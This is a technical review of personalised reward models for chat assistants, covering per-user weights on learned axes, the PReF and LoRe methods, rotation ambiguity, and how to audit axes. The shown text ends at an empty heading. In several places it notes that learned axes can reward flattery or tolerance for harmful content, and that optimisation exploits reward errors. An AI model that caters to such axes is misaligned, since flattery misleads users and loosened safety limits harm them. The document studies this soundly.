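# What the adjustable dimensions of personalised reward models encode, and which of them users should control

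## What is a reward model, and how can it treat users differently?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how well people will like that answer compared with other answers to the same prompt. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to "help me word this condolence letter", but almost anyone can read two drafts and choose the one they prefer, so developers of chat assistants rely on predictions of those preferences.

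A standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user. Personalised reward models have some parameters that differ between users, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. In a common design, the only personal part is a small set of weights. The model scores each answer on a few learned dimensions, or axes, and each user's weights determine how much, and in which direction, each axis counts. Nobody names the axes in advance. One may turn out to track a taste for bullet points, another a liking for flattery, and another a tolerance for harmful content, so a company that lets users control the axes should know what each one tracks.

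### From choices to scores

Raters, the people whose choices serve as training data, see a prompt with two answers and pick one. The prompt, the two answers and the record of the choice make up a preference pair. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

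P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only relative to another reward.

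The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the parameters more. Raters need not give reasons for their choices. The score can reflect anything that separates chosen answers from rejected ones, including accuracy, warmth or length.

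A trained reward model can shape a language model's answers in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want and hard optimisation exploits its errors. In the other method, best-of-n, the unchanged language model generates n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of chat products often use techniques of this kind.

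Preference training is now one of several stages in training an assistant, alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, the preference stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can be expected to differ on these.

### One score for people who disagree

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) describe a subjective question with two answers, where 51% of users prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves the same 49% of users unhappy every time. Or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The share of disappointing replies is nearly the same (49%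 against 50%), but the second approach spreads them across all users.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51/49 split in preferences corresponds to a reward gap of just 0.04. The gap is the same whether the population has two camps with firm views or consists of people who are close to indifferent and would be content with either answer. In both cases, best-of-n would choose the answer that 51% prefer every time.

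Barreto and colleagues restate the argument as a guessing game. A player picks one of two answers, and then a user drawn at random accepts or rejects it. The best strategy is to pick the answer most users prefer, which wins 51% of rounds in the example. If the player sees who the user is before picking, and users have consistent preferences, the win rate rises to 100%. In general, seeing the user first can never lower the best achievable win rate, and it raises the rate whenever users prefer different answers.

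The single score can also give some users' preferences more weight than others'. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives that, for normally distributed data, the standard method recovers a weighted mean of people's preferences, with more weight on those who are undecided. A user's influence grows with the variance of their choice, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick the first answer. If one user is torn between two answers (p = 0.5) and another is nearly certain (p = 0.95), the variance is 0.25 for the first user and about 0.05 for the second. People with strong preferences therefore count for less, even though the method is meant to find out what people want.

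Personalisation isn't always worthwhile. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary training captures users' preferences perfectly well when they all prefer the same answer. They found that among the five most active annotators in a set of paired summaries of Reddit posts, at least one disagreed with the majority on 49% of the pairs. But the majority's choice still matched each annotator's own 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves only modest room for improvement. Barreto and colleagues add that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more training data to reach the same accuracy.

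### Weights for each user

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a cover letter. Answer A is short and complimentary, while answer B goes through the letter line by line and gives little praise. Both are scored on two axes, detail and praise. A scores one unit lower than B on detail and 1.5 units higher on praise, so the difference, A minus B, is (−1, 1.5). A user's reward for an answer is the sum of its scores on the two axes, each multiplied by that user's weight for the axis.

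| User | Weight on detail | Weight on praise | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 1 | 0.2 | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Jonas | 0.2 | 1 | −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3 | 0.79 |

The answers and their scores on the axes are the same in both rows, so the ranking reverses only because the weights differ. Weights can also be negative. A third user who finds praise off-putting, with weights of 1 and −0.5, would choose A about 15% of the time.

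A single reward model fitted to equal numbers of choices from Mira and Jonas scores A slightly higher than B, because A wins 56% of the pooled comparisons. A best-of-n system using that model gives A to both users, which matches their choices 56% of the time. Giving B to Mira and A to Jonas would match their choices 73% of the time.

Barreto and colleagues use this same weighted sum, and so does *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which treats each person's weights as a draw from an unknown population. Unlike in the cover-letter example, nobody supplies axes such as "detail" and "praise". Training has to learn the axes and the weights jointly, from choices labelled with an anonymous identifier for each rater. A few comparisons are then enough to estimate a new user's weights, and best-of-n can apply them without retraining the language model. Barreto and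 colleagues tested this with up to 40 candidate answers per prompt and 30 comparisons from each new user. The personalised choice beat the choice of an ordinary reward model, by a margin that grew with the number of candidates. However, their users were simulated, with likes and dislikes over 13 computable text features such as length, so the result shows that the method can recover tastes of this form, but not how closely real people's tastes fit it.

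### Shared leaning and spread

Finding that rewards go up with praise does not establish that users differ over praise. Consider three populations:

| Weights on praise | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half have 0.2, half have 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Half have −0.6, half have 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The average weight measures a preference that most users share. The variance measures how much users differ, so only a feature whose weight varies can produce an axis that distinguishes them. In the first population, praise has a strong average weight and no variance, so an ordinary reward model handles it and a personalised one has nothing to add. In the last population, everybody cares about praise, but some like it and others dislike it, so the average weight is zero. Someone studying only averages would wrongly conclude that praise is irrelevant.

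Economists have long drawn this distinction in mixed logit models, where the coefficients behind people's choices vary across a population. *MixDPO* (2026) applies the idea to language models, but only to a single number, the overall strength of preference. The mean of its distribution is the typical strength, and the variance measures how much that strength varies.

The two cases also call for different remedies. If flattery raises the reward for every user, the problem is in the part of the model that all users share, and a personal setting for flattery would not change the default. If users differ in how much they want flattery, someone has to decide whether the model should follow each user's preference.

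Five datasets recur in research on these questions, and they differ in how much they can reveal about spread.

- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves.
- Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, collects votes from visitors to an open website who compare two anonymous answers, usually from different models.
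- PRISM is the work of Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, who had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate answers by 21 models across 8,011 conversations, with every rating linked to a profile of the rater.
- Community Alignment, from Meta, holds 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, many of whom contributed several conversations.
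- UltraFeedback contains no human choices. A language model rated answers written by other models.

A dataset that doesn't record which rater made each choice can show the raters' overall preference, but not how much they differ. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable towards the user than the rejected one. In HH-RLHF, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. These overall preferences for agreement are fairly weak, but individual preferences may not be. The HH-RLHF figure would be the same if every rater slightly preferred agreement, or if a large group sought it out and a smaller group strongly disliked it.

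PRISM offers some evidence on both quantities. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, which is roughly three times the variance of the other ratings. Nearly all participants wanted accurate answers, but they disagreed about whether a model should share their values. These figures are a rough guide to the weights a reward model would learn, because the high ratings had less room to vary near the top of the scale, and survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices.

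Even with good records, the answers users choose between have to differ. If A and B contain the same amount of praise, the weight on praise is multiplied by zero, so the choice carries no information about that weight. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. People's preferences ranged widely between secular and traditional values, and between self-expression and security. The models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of human preferences. Most sets of four sampled answers included none that expressed traditional values. A reward model trained on such sets would have little chance of learning the secular-traditional axis, however much people differ along it. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues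 therefore prompted a model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values.

### What an audit asks

Someone auditing a personalised reward model starts with a few unnamed axes and a table of weights, and has to work out what each axis represents. This is hard because practitioners lack a clear understanding of what feedback data encodes, as Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) note in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. The auditor must then judge whether each axis reflects legitimate taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives concise versus detailed explanations as a case where people differ without either side being wrong, and few would object to a setting for that. People also differ in their tolerance for dangerous instructions, but calling this taste doesn't settle whether a product should cater to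 it. The last question is who should control each axis. Gârbacea argues for personalisation within fixed safety limits, which requires knowing which axes affect those limits. This is worth checking, since Dong and colleagues found that personalising reward models could reduce performance on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. An axis may also combine preferences that an auditor would want to separate. If the raters who liked detail also happened to accept riskier answers, training could combine both preferences in one axis, and a user who asked for fuller explanations would also get riskier answers.

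## How are the axes learned from people's choices?

In 2025, three groups proposed nearly the same method for learning axes and user weights together. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version a reward-feature model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from "low-rank reward modeling". The methods differ mainly in how they keep training stable and in which weights a user may have.

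### Shared axes, personal weights

The reward of answer y to prompt x for user u is an inner product, the weighted sum from the cover-letter example written for K axes:

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

φ is a neural network, shared by all users, that outputs a score for each of the K axes, and w_u is the user's list of K weights. Barreto and colleagues built φ from a small language model, replacing the single reward output with K outputs. Bose and colleagues kept an existing reward model unchanged and learned only a matrix that turns its 4,096-number internal summary of an answer into K scores. With 6 axes and 643 raters, their design has about 28,000 adjustable numbers, which is very few for a reward model.

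The loss on one choice is the ordinary reward-model loss with the rater's weighted sum in place of the single reward:

loss = −log σ( w_u · [φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)] )

Training adjusts the axes and all the raters' weights at the same time to lower the total loss. Suppose Mira, whose weights are 1 on detail and 0.2 on praise, picks answer B over answer A. B scores 1 point higher than A on detail and 1.5 points lower on praise, so the model gives B a lead of 0.7, and the loss is 0.40. The next training step changes her weights in proportion to these score differences, which raises her weight on detail and lowers her weight on praise. It also raises B's scores relative to A's in proportion to her weights, so the push is five times as strong on the detail axis as on the praise axis.

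All raters share the axes, so training repeatedly pushes the axes towards patterns that help predict many people's choices. This only works if there are few axes. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many axes, or too flexible a network, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and nothing it learned would carry over to a new person.

Bose and colleagues trace the idea to recommender systems, which work with a huge table of users and items where most entries are missing. These systems rely on the assumption that a few numbers per user and a few per item can reproduce the whole table. A film catalogue is a fixed list, but the possible prompts and answers are practically endless, so φ has to compute the numbers for each prompt and answer from their text.

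### Starting from a table of votes

Fitting the axes and the weights together is harder than fitting either alone. The loss depends on their product, so training can settle on many different solutions, some of them poor. The random starting point affects which one it reaches.

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compute a starting point from the raters' choices. They arrange the choices in a table A, with a row for each rater, a column for each pair of answers, and a 1 wherever the rater picked the first answer. A singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, splits this table into layers, each made from one number per rater and one number per pair, and orders the layers by how much of the table they account for. Keeping the first K layers gives starting weights (U√Σ) and starting score differences (√ΣVᵀ). They train the network φ to reproduce those score differences from the text, then refine the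 weights and the network by training with the logistic loss.

Training also penalises the squared size of the user weights. Doubling every weight and halving every axis score leaves all predictions unchanged, so without a penalty the numbers can drift to extreme values. Other ways of mixing the axes also leave the predictions unchanged, which matters to anyone who wants to name the axes. In ten training runs per variant, leaving out either the decomposition or the penalty made the results more variable. Without the decomposition, this instability harmed accuracy on new users most.

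The decomposition needs many raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants had their own conversations, so their choices do not overlap in this way. Shenfeld and colleagues, who consider the learning problem ill-posed without overlap, filled in the table with simulated choices. Bose and colleagues nevertheless trained on PRISM's real choices, relying on φ to identify similar differences between answers across different prompts.

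### A newcomer's first answers

For a new user, the system freezes φ and estimates only the user's weights, w_u. Each comparison then provides K known score differences and the user's choice, so the weights can be found by logistic regression. This problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Some comparisons reveal more than others. If a user has already answered five questions about detail, a sixth adds little. Shenfeld and colleagues keep a running tally of the evidence in a matrix:

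H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the comparisons so far. For each comparison, d lists the differences between the two answers' axis scores, and p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer. β is the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The next comparison should be the one with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which measures how uncertain the prediction still is.

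If a user has answered five comparisons that each differed by one unit in detail and not at all in praise, with p = 0.5 for each and β = 0.1, then H is 1.35 for detail and 0.1 for praise. The uncertainty for another one-unit difference would be 0.86 in detail and 3.16 in praise, so the system next picks a comparison that differs in praise. In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

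The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, so someone who has answered nothing gets zero on every axis and the model rates all answers as equally good. The average user's weights would be a better default. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, writes the weights as w_u = G + b_u, where G is common to all users and b_u is a personal deviation, and penalises only the deviation. Users with little data therefore stay close to G. An auditor can also measure the shared leaning from G and the spread between users from the variance of b_u. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) similarly learns common starting weights, which one or a few training steps can adapt to a new user's tastes.

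A single best estimate of a user's tastes also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) compare a user who always favours the same style with one whose choices are scattered across several. A single estimate treats both users' tastes as equally well known. Their method instead represents each user by a probability distribution over tastes, and training gives less weight to choices for which the resulting reward is uncertain.

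### Weights that cannot be negative

Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. PReF and reward-feature models have no such rule, which changes what an axis can mean because a user's weight on it can be negative.

Under this rule, the model cannot give a user a negative weight on any axis. The user from the cover-letter example who finds praise off-putting, with a weight of −0.5, could at best be treated as indifferent to it. Training can get around this by learning a second axis on which plain answers score high, but then one taste takes up two axes. An auditor who found only the praise axis would wrongly conclude that praise can never lower an answer's score for any user.

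The rule also makes every user's reward a weighted average of the axes. If all the axes rank answer A above answer B, no setting of the weights can rank B above A for any user. If training adds the same quantity to every axis, say a liking for accuracy, it adds that quantity to every user's reward, because the weights sum to one. An axis in LoRe is therefore best read as the complete reward function of an imaginary user who puts all their weight on it, whereas an axis in PReF can be just a contrast, such as formal against informal. In a control panel built on LoRe, unlike one built on PReF, raising one weight would have to lower others.

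The benefit is that weights on a fixed scale can't drift to extreme values as they can in PReF.

### Axes from embeddings alone

Most preference datasets don't record who made which choice. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes decomposed reward models, which don't need that information. The method uses a language model to turn each answer in a pair into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes an axis.

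Their argument for this starts from an ordinary reward model whose last layer is a weight vector w. Let z be the difference vector of a pair. Training maximises the average of log σ(w · z), minus a penalty λ‖w‖², and at the maximum the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] − 2λw = 0

When w · z is small, 1 − σ(w · z) is roughly 1/2 + c(w · z) for a constant c. If the difference vectors average to zero, the 1/2 drops out and leaves

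cΣw = 2λw, where Σ = E[zzᵀ]

This is the equation for an eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ, and the principal components are exactly those eigenvectors.

The link is weaker than the approximate one Luo and colleagues describe. The constant c is −1/4, λ is positive, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so only w = 0 solves the equation. The problem arises because centring the vectors removes the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, from which a reward model learns what people prefer. The derivation therefore gives no reason to expect the directions of greatest variance to be the ones people care about, so the case for the method depends on its results.

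Principal components also have no inherent sign, so the analysis can find a "humour" direction without showing which end people like. To fit a new user, Luo and colleagues measure the loss L_i of each direction on a few of the user's choices and set its weight in proportion to e^(−L_i). These weights, too, are positive and sum to one.

In the tests, a "user" was a category of test items, such as humour or scientific rigour. With five example choices per category and a small reward model, average accuracy over five categories rose from 71% for a single reward to 90% for 100 principal components. Weighting 100 random directions in the same way gave 85%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to reweight. Using principal components instead of random directions added the other five points.

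Barreto and colleagues ran a test that suggests the opposite. They trained an ordinary reward model without rater identifiers, then refitted its last layer to each simulated user. The refitted models predicted those users' choices no better than the unpersonalised model did. The two tests measured different things, since distinguishing humour from rigour means telling kinds of text apart, whereas the simulated users disagreed about the same texts.

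### Latent codes, traits and experts

Variational preference learning, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), predates the factorised designs. An encoder network compresses a user's past choices into a latent code, and a second network computes the reward from the code and the answer's embedding. Training adds noise to the codes so that the reward model gives sensible scores across the whole space of codes and can handle unfamiliar users. Because the reward is not a weighted sum, changing one number in the code can make praise count for more in one answer and less in another, so the model has no fixed axes to name.

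Variational preference learning has had mixed results in other groups' comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model, acting for simulated users, judge personalised responses against default ones. After 5 answers from a user, the personalised responses won 78% of the time with variational preference learning and 77% with PReF. After 20 answers, they won 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. On data from PRISM's real participants, Bose and colleagues found that variational preference learning predicted new users' choices 58% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary reward model. Lee, Kweon and colleagues attribute weak results with scarce data to posterior collapse, in which the codes stop carrying information about the user.

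A company that already has data about its users can compute their weights from that data. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) multiply a list of each person's traits, such as age and education, by a learned matrix to get that person's weights. This gives newcomers weights before they have made any choices, but two people with the same recorded traits always get the same weights, even if their preferences differ.

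In a mixture of experts, the weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, who audited what such experts represent, give the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ_k π_k(x) r_k(x, y)

Each expert r_k is a small reward function, and the router π is a network that reads the prompt and outputs non-negative weights summing to one. A cooking question might go mostly to one expert and a legal question to another. The training loss on a choice is

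loss = −log Σ_k π_k(x) σ( r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected) )

This method averages the experts' probabilities instead of their rewards, so each expert is corrected based on its own prediction, which tends to make the experts differ. Training needs no rater identifiers. The model is then personalised by adjusting the router using one user's choices.

### Simulated users and real ones

Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each like or dislike 13 text features, which allows 8,192 different raters. A simulated rater always picks the answer with the higher total score on those features, whereas real raters are less consistent. They trained the reward-feature model on about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and tested it on 500 new simulated raters. With 10 choices from each, the model predicted about 70% of their preferences, and 30 choices were enough for it to adapt well. GPT-4o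 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance when given the same 10 choices in their prompts. In a further experiment, existing reward models simulated the raters. None of these tests used an individual person's choices.

Bose and colleagues tested both simulated and real users. The table gives accuracy on people who were not in the training data.

| Test | New users | Choices from each | Ordinary reward model | LoRe |
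|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated test favours LoRe because each PersonalLLM user is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's advantage over the ordinary model fell from 6 points to 2 when each training rater supplied 150 choices instead of 100, mainly because the ordinary model improved with more data.

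The PRISM result is the strongest evidence from real people. LoRe did as well on these newcomers as on the raters it had trained on, which is surprising because four choices are very little data for estimating a set of weights. However, Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence for personalised methods mixed, citing studies in which ordinary reward models often matched or beat them.

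Of the three groups, only Shenfeld and colleagues have shown personalised answers to the people they were meant for. They learned the axes from 84 simulated users, each with two of 14 traits such as "concise" or "humorous", and then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 comparisons to set the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a personalised one. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

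Some of that margin may come from rewriting rather than personal taste, because only the personalised answer was rewritten. GPT-4o rewrote its own answer in many styles, and the system kept the version that best fitted the volunteer's weights. Comparing that version with one chosen for a different volunteer would have shown how much the personal weights contributed.

PReF's higher figures come from simulations. In a test on PRISM prompts, GPT-4o simulated the participants from their survey profiles. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after 5 choices and 80% after 10, while answers that followed the participants' own written instructions to the model won 62% of the time. PReF's results therefore reflect how well it predicts the choices GPT-4o makes when simulating the participants.

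### How many axes?

More axes can express finer differences between people, but each one adds a weight that the system has to estimate from a new user's few answers. Bose and colleagues try from 2 to 50 axes and keep the number that best predicts held-out choices. Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six axes, with 40 answers per user on PRISM prompts. Their singular value decomposition suggested about the same number, because the layers after the first few accounted for little of the table. They suggest using that drop-off as a shortcut for choosing the number of axes.

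The figure of six comes from simulated choices, so it doesn't establish that people's tastes in answers have six dimensions. It depends on how many ways GPT-4o varied its role-play and on the budget of 40 answers. The best number of axes can also differ from the number of underlying tastes. Barreto and colleagues' simulated raters had 13 tastes, but accuracy held up across more and less varied populations only when the model had at least 32 axes. Luo and colleagues saw gains up to about 100 directions, though fewer sometimes did better when there were only three example choices. An auditor can therefore expect some axes to share a taste and others to combine several.

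### Why the number of raters matters

Collecting more choices from the same raters helps only up to a point. Barreto and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss over the whole population of users. With m raters who make n choices each, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm (V_within/n + V_between) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

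V_within is how much the loss varies between choices by the same rater, and V_between is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. The number of choices per rater, n, divides only V_within, so only adding raters can shrink the V_between term.

The next table applies the formula to a loss scaled between 0 and 1, with δ = 0.05 and illustrative variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them.

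| Raters | Choices per rater | Total choices | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, collecting unlimited answers from each barely lowers the bound compared with collecting 100 from each. Spreading the same 10,000 choices over 1,000 people cuts it by almost three quarters. For a fixed number of choices, the bound is lowest with one choice per rater. That isn't practical, because a single choice reveals very little about a rater's weights, but the result still supports recruiting many raters.

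The raters also have to differ in how much weight they give each quality relative to the others. Suppose everyone in the training data had Mira's weights, 1 on detail and 0.2 on praise. Their choices would depend only on detail + 0.2 × praise, and the model could learn that sum perfectly without separating its parts. It would then have no axis for describing Jonas, who cares mostly about praise, however many questions he answered.

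Kang proves a formal version of this for a system that keeps learning from its users. Suppose the users' weights together cover every direction of the axis space that could change which answer is best for someone, and each user's best answer is clearly ahead of the runner-up. Then the total reward lost to wrong picks stays bounded however long the system runs. If the weights don't cover all those directions, the total loss keeps growing, at least logarithmically, for a broad class of learning methods.

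This limit may explain why some PReF volunteers preferred the personalised answers almost every time while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the axes, learned from simulated users who varied on only seven attributes, may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

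## Do the axes record differences between people?

A learned axis can help predict people's choices without matching any way in which people differ. Many sets of axes give exactly the same predictions, so the set a training run produces is partly arbitrary. An axis may also reflect how answers or prompts vary, even if everyone who judged them has the same taste.

### One model, many sets of axes

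In the cover-letter example, the two axes were detail and praise. Suppose training had found these two instead:

first axis = (detail + praise) / √2

second axis = (praise − detail) / √2

This rotates the original pair of axes by 45 degrees. The first axis now measures the total amount of detail and praise in an answer, and the second measures how much more praise than detail it has. The difference between answers A and B changes from (−1, 1.5) to (0.354, 1.768), and the users' weights rotate in the same way.

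| User | Weights on detail and praise | Weights on the rotated axes | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | (1, 0.2) | (0.849, −0.566) | 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7 |
| Jonas | (0.2, 1) | (0.849, 0.566) | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 |

The rewards are the same as before, and would be for any other pair of answers. But the rotation changes how the two people compare. On the original axes, both like detail and praise, to different degrees. On the rotated axes, they have the same weight on the first and weights of opposite sign on the second. The variance of their weights is 0.16 on each original axis, but 0 on the first rotated axis and 0.32 on the second. An auditor looking for axes that divide users would therefore find two mild divisions on the original axes and one sharp division on the rotated ones.

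Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the same freedom exists for any invertible matrix R, meaning any matrix whose effect another matrix can undo:

w · φ = (R⁻ᵀw) · (Rφ)

The matrix can stretch or slant the axes as well as rotate them. Suppose the first axis is still detail but the second becomes detail plus praise. Jonas's weights are then (−0.8, 1). The weight of 1 on the second axis also adds 1 to his weight on detail, and the −0.8 on the first axis brings that down to 0.2. His mild liking for detail now looks like a strong dislike, even though the detail axis hasn't changed. Nobody can interpret a user's weight on one axis without knowing what the other axes contain.

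Even with a single axis, comparisons can leave its direction or scale undetermined. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns one reward and a signed trust score for each rater. Reversing the reward and all the trust scores together leaves every choice probability unchanged, so which version the model learns depends on how the reward is initialised. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each answer's reward has a mean and a standard deviation, and multiplying both by the same positive number changes no predicted choice. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine how large the variation is. The paper proposes adding information about whether each individual answer clears two fixed thresholds.

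Changing the axes never changes the predicted choices, each user's ranking of the answers, or the space the axes span, which is the set of reward functions that some choice of weights could produce. It also doesn't change how much users disagree over a particular pair of answers. Mira's and Jonas's reward differences for A and B, −0.7 and 1.3, have a variance of 1.0 whichever axes the model uses. An auditor can therefore say more reliably how much users differ over a given pair of answers than how much they differ on "axis 3".

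### What could settle the choice of axes

PReF's penalty on large user weights doesn't rule out rotations. Mira's squared weights add up to 1.04 both before and after the 45-degree turn. Other constraints remove more of the freedom, but each relies on an assumption about people or answers.

Principal components must be at right angles to one another and are ordered by the variance they account for, so only their signs are left open, unless two components have equal variance. But separate tastes needn't be at right angles in a language model's embeddings, so one component may reflect several tastes. When Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 components of a small reward model, one was the best, or joint best, at predicting both humour and user-friendliness, and another was the best at predicting both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

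A sparsity penalty favours axes on which each user has few sizeable weights. Mira's and Jonas's absolute weights add up to 2.4 on the detail and praise axes and 2.83 on the rotated axes, so the penalty is lower on the original pair. However, turning the original axes by 11 degrees, just enough to make one of Mira's weights zero, lowers the total to 2.35. Sparsity finds the underlying tastes only if each person cares about few of them.

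Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the 45-degree rotation, which gives Mira a negative weight, but it still allows more than one set of axes. The axes could be detail and praise, suitably scaled, or the complete reward functions of Mira and Jonas, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both sets meet the requirement and predict the same choices. The requirement makes every user a blend of a few types, but it doesn't determine how extreme those types are.

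Developers can also add handcrafted features, which Barreto and colleagues suggest for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality. Training can't rotate these features because a fixed rule computes them. But the list may be incomplete, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that leaving out something that influences people's choices biases the estimates for the remaining features.

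### Do the same axes come back?

One practical test is to retrain the model from a different random seed and look for the same axes. Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a dense vector as a few active features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In those with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across runs.

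Small sets of features can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature autoencoder five times and found a close match for 93% of features, on average, between any two runs. Personalised reward models usually have closer to 15 axes than 131,000, so their axes may also be stable. But an autoencoder has no user weights that could undo a rotation, so its result doesn't guarantee that a reward model's axes will be stable.

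*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features which change between runs still reflect reproducible low-dimensional structure. In its synthetic tests, training recovered the space containing the true features but not the features themselves. Two runs of a reward model should therefore be compared by the spaces their axes span. If weighted sums of one run's axes can reproduce the other's scores, the runs have learned the same space, even if no axis in one resembles an axis in the other.

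Repeating the analysis with different people is a stronger test of whether an axis records a human difference. Higashi (2026) did this in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, using ten datasets of judgments about faces, artworks, jokes and other things, none involving reward models. In one dataset, 2,501 people each rated the attractiveness of the same 102 faces. Higashi subtracted each rater's average and each face's average, which left 47% of the variance, then split the raters at random into two halves. The main components of the remaining variance were nearly identical in both halves, with cosines from 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and random noise would not produce that agreement.

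Higashi also shows that flexible axes can hide opposition between people. One model could represent raters as holding the majority's preferences more or less strongly, but not as reversing them. A second model could also represent reversals. In a simulation where 10% of raters had reversed tastes, the second model predicted only slightly better, because the first had learned axes that captured part of the reversal. A separate check detected the reversed raters by estimating each person's weights directly from their ratings. The absence of negative weights in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that nobody dislikes what the majority likes.

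### Variation between answers, contexts and people

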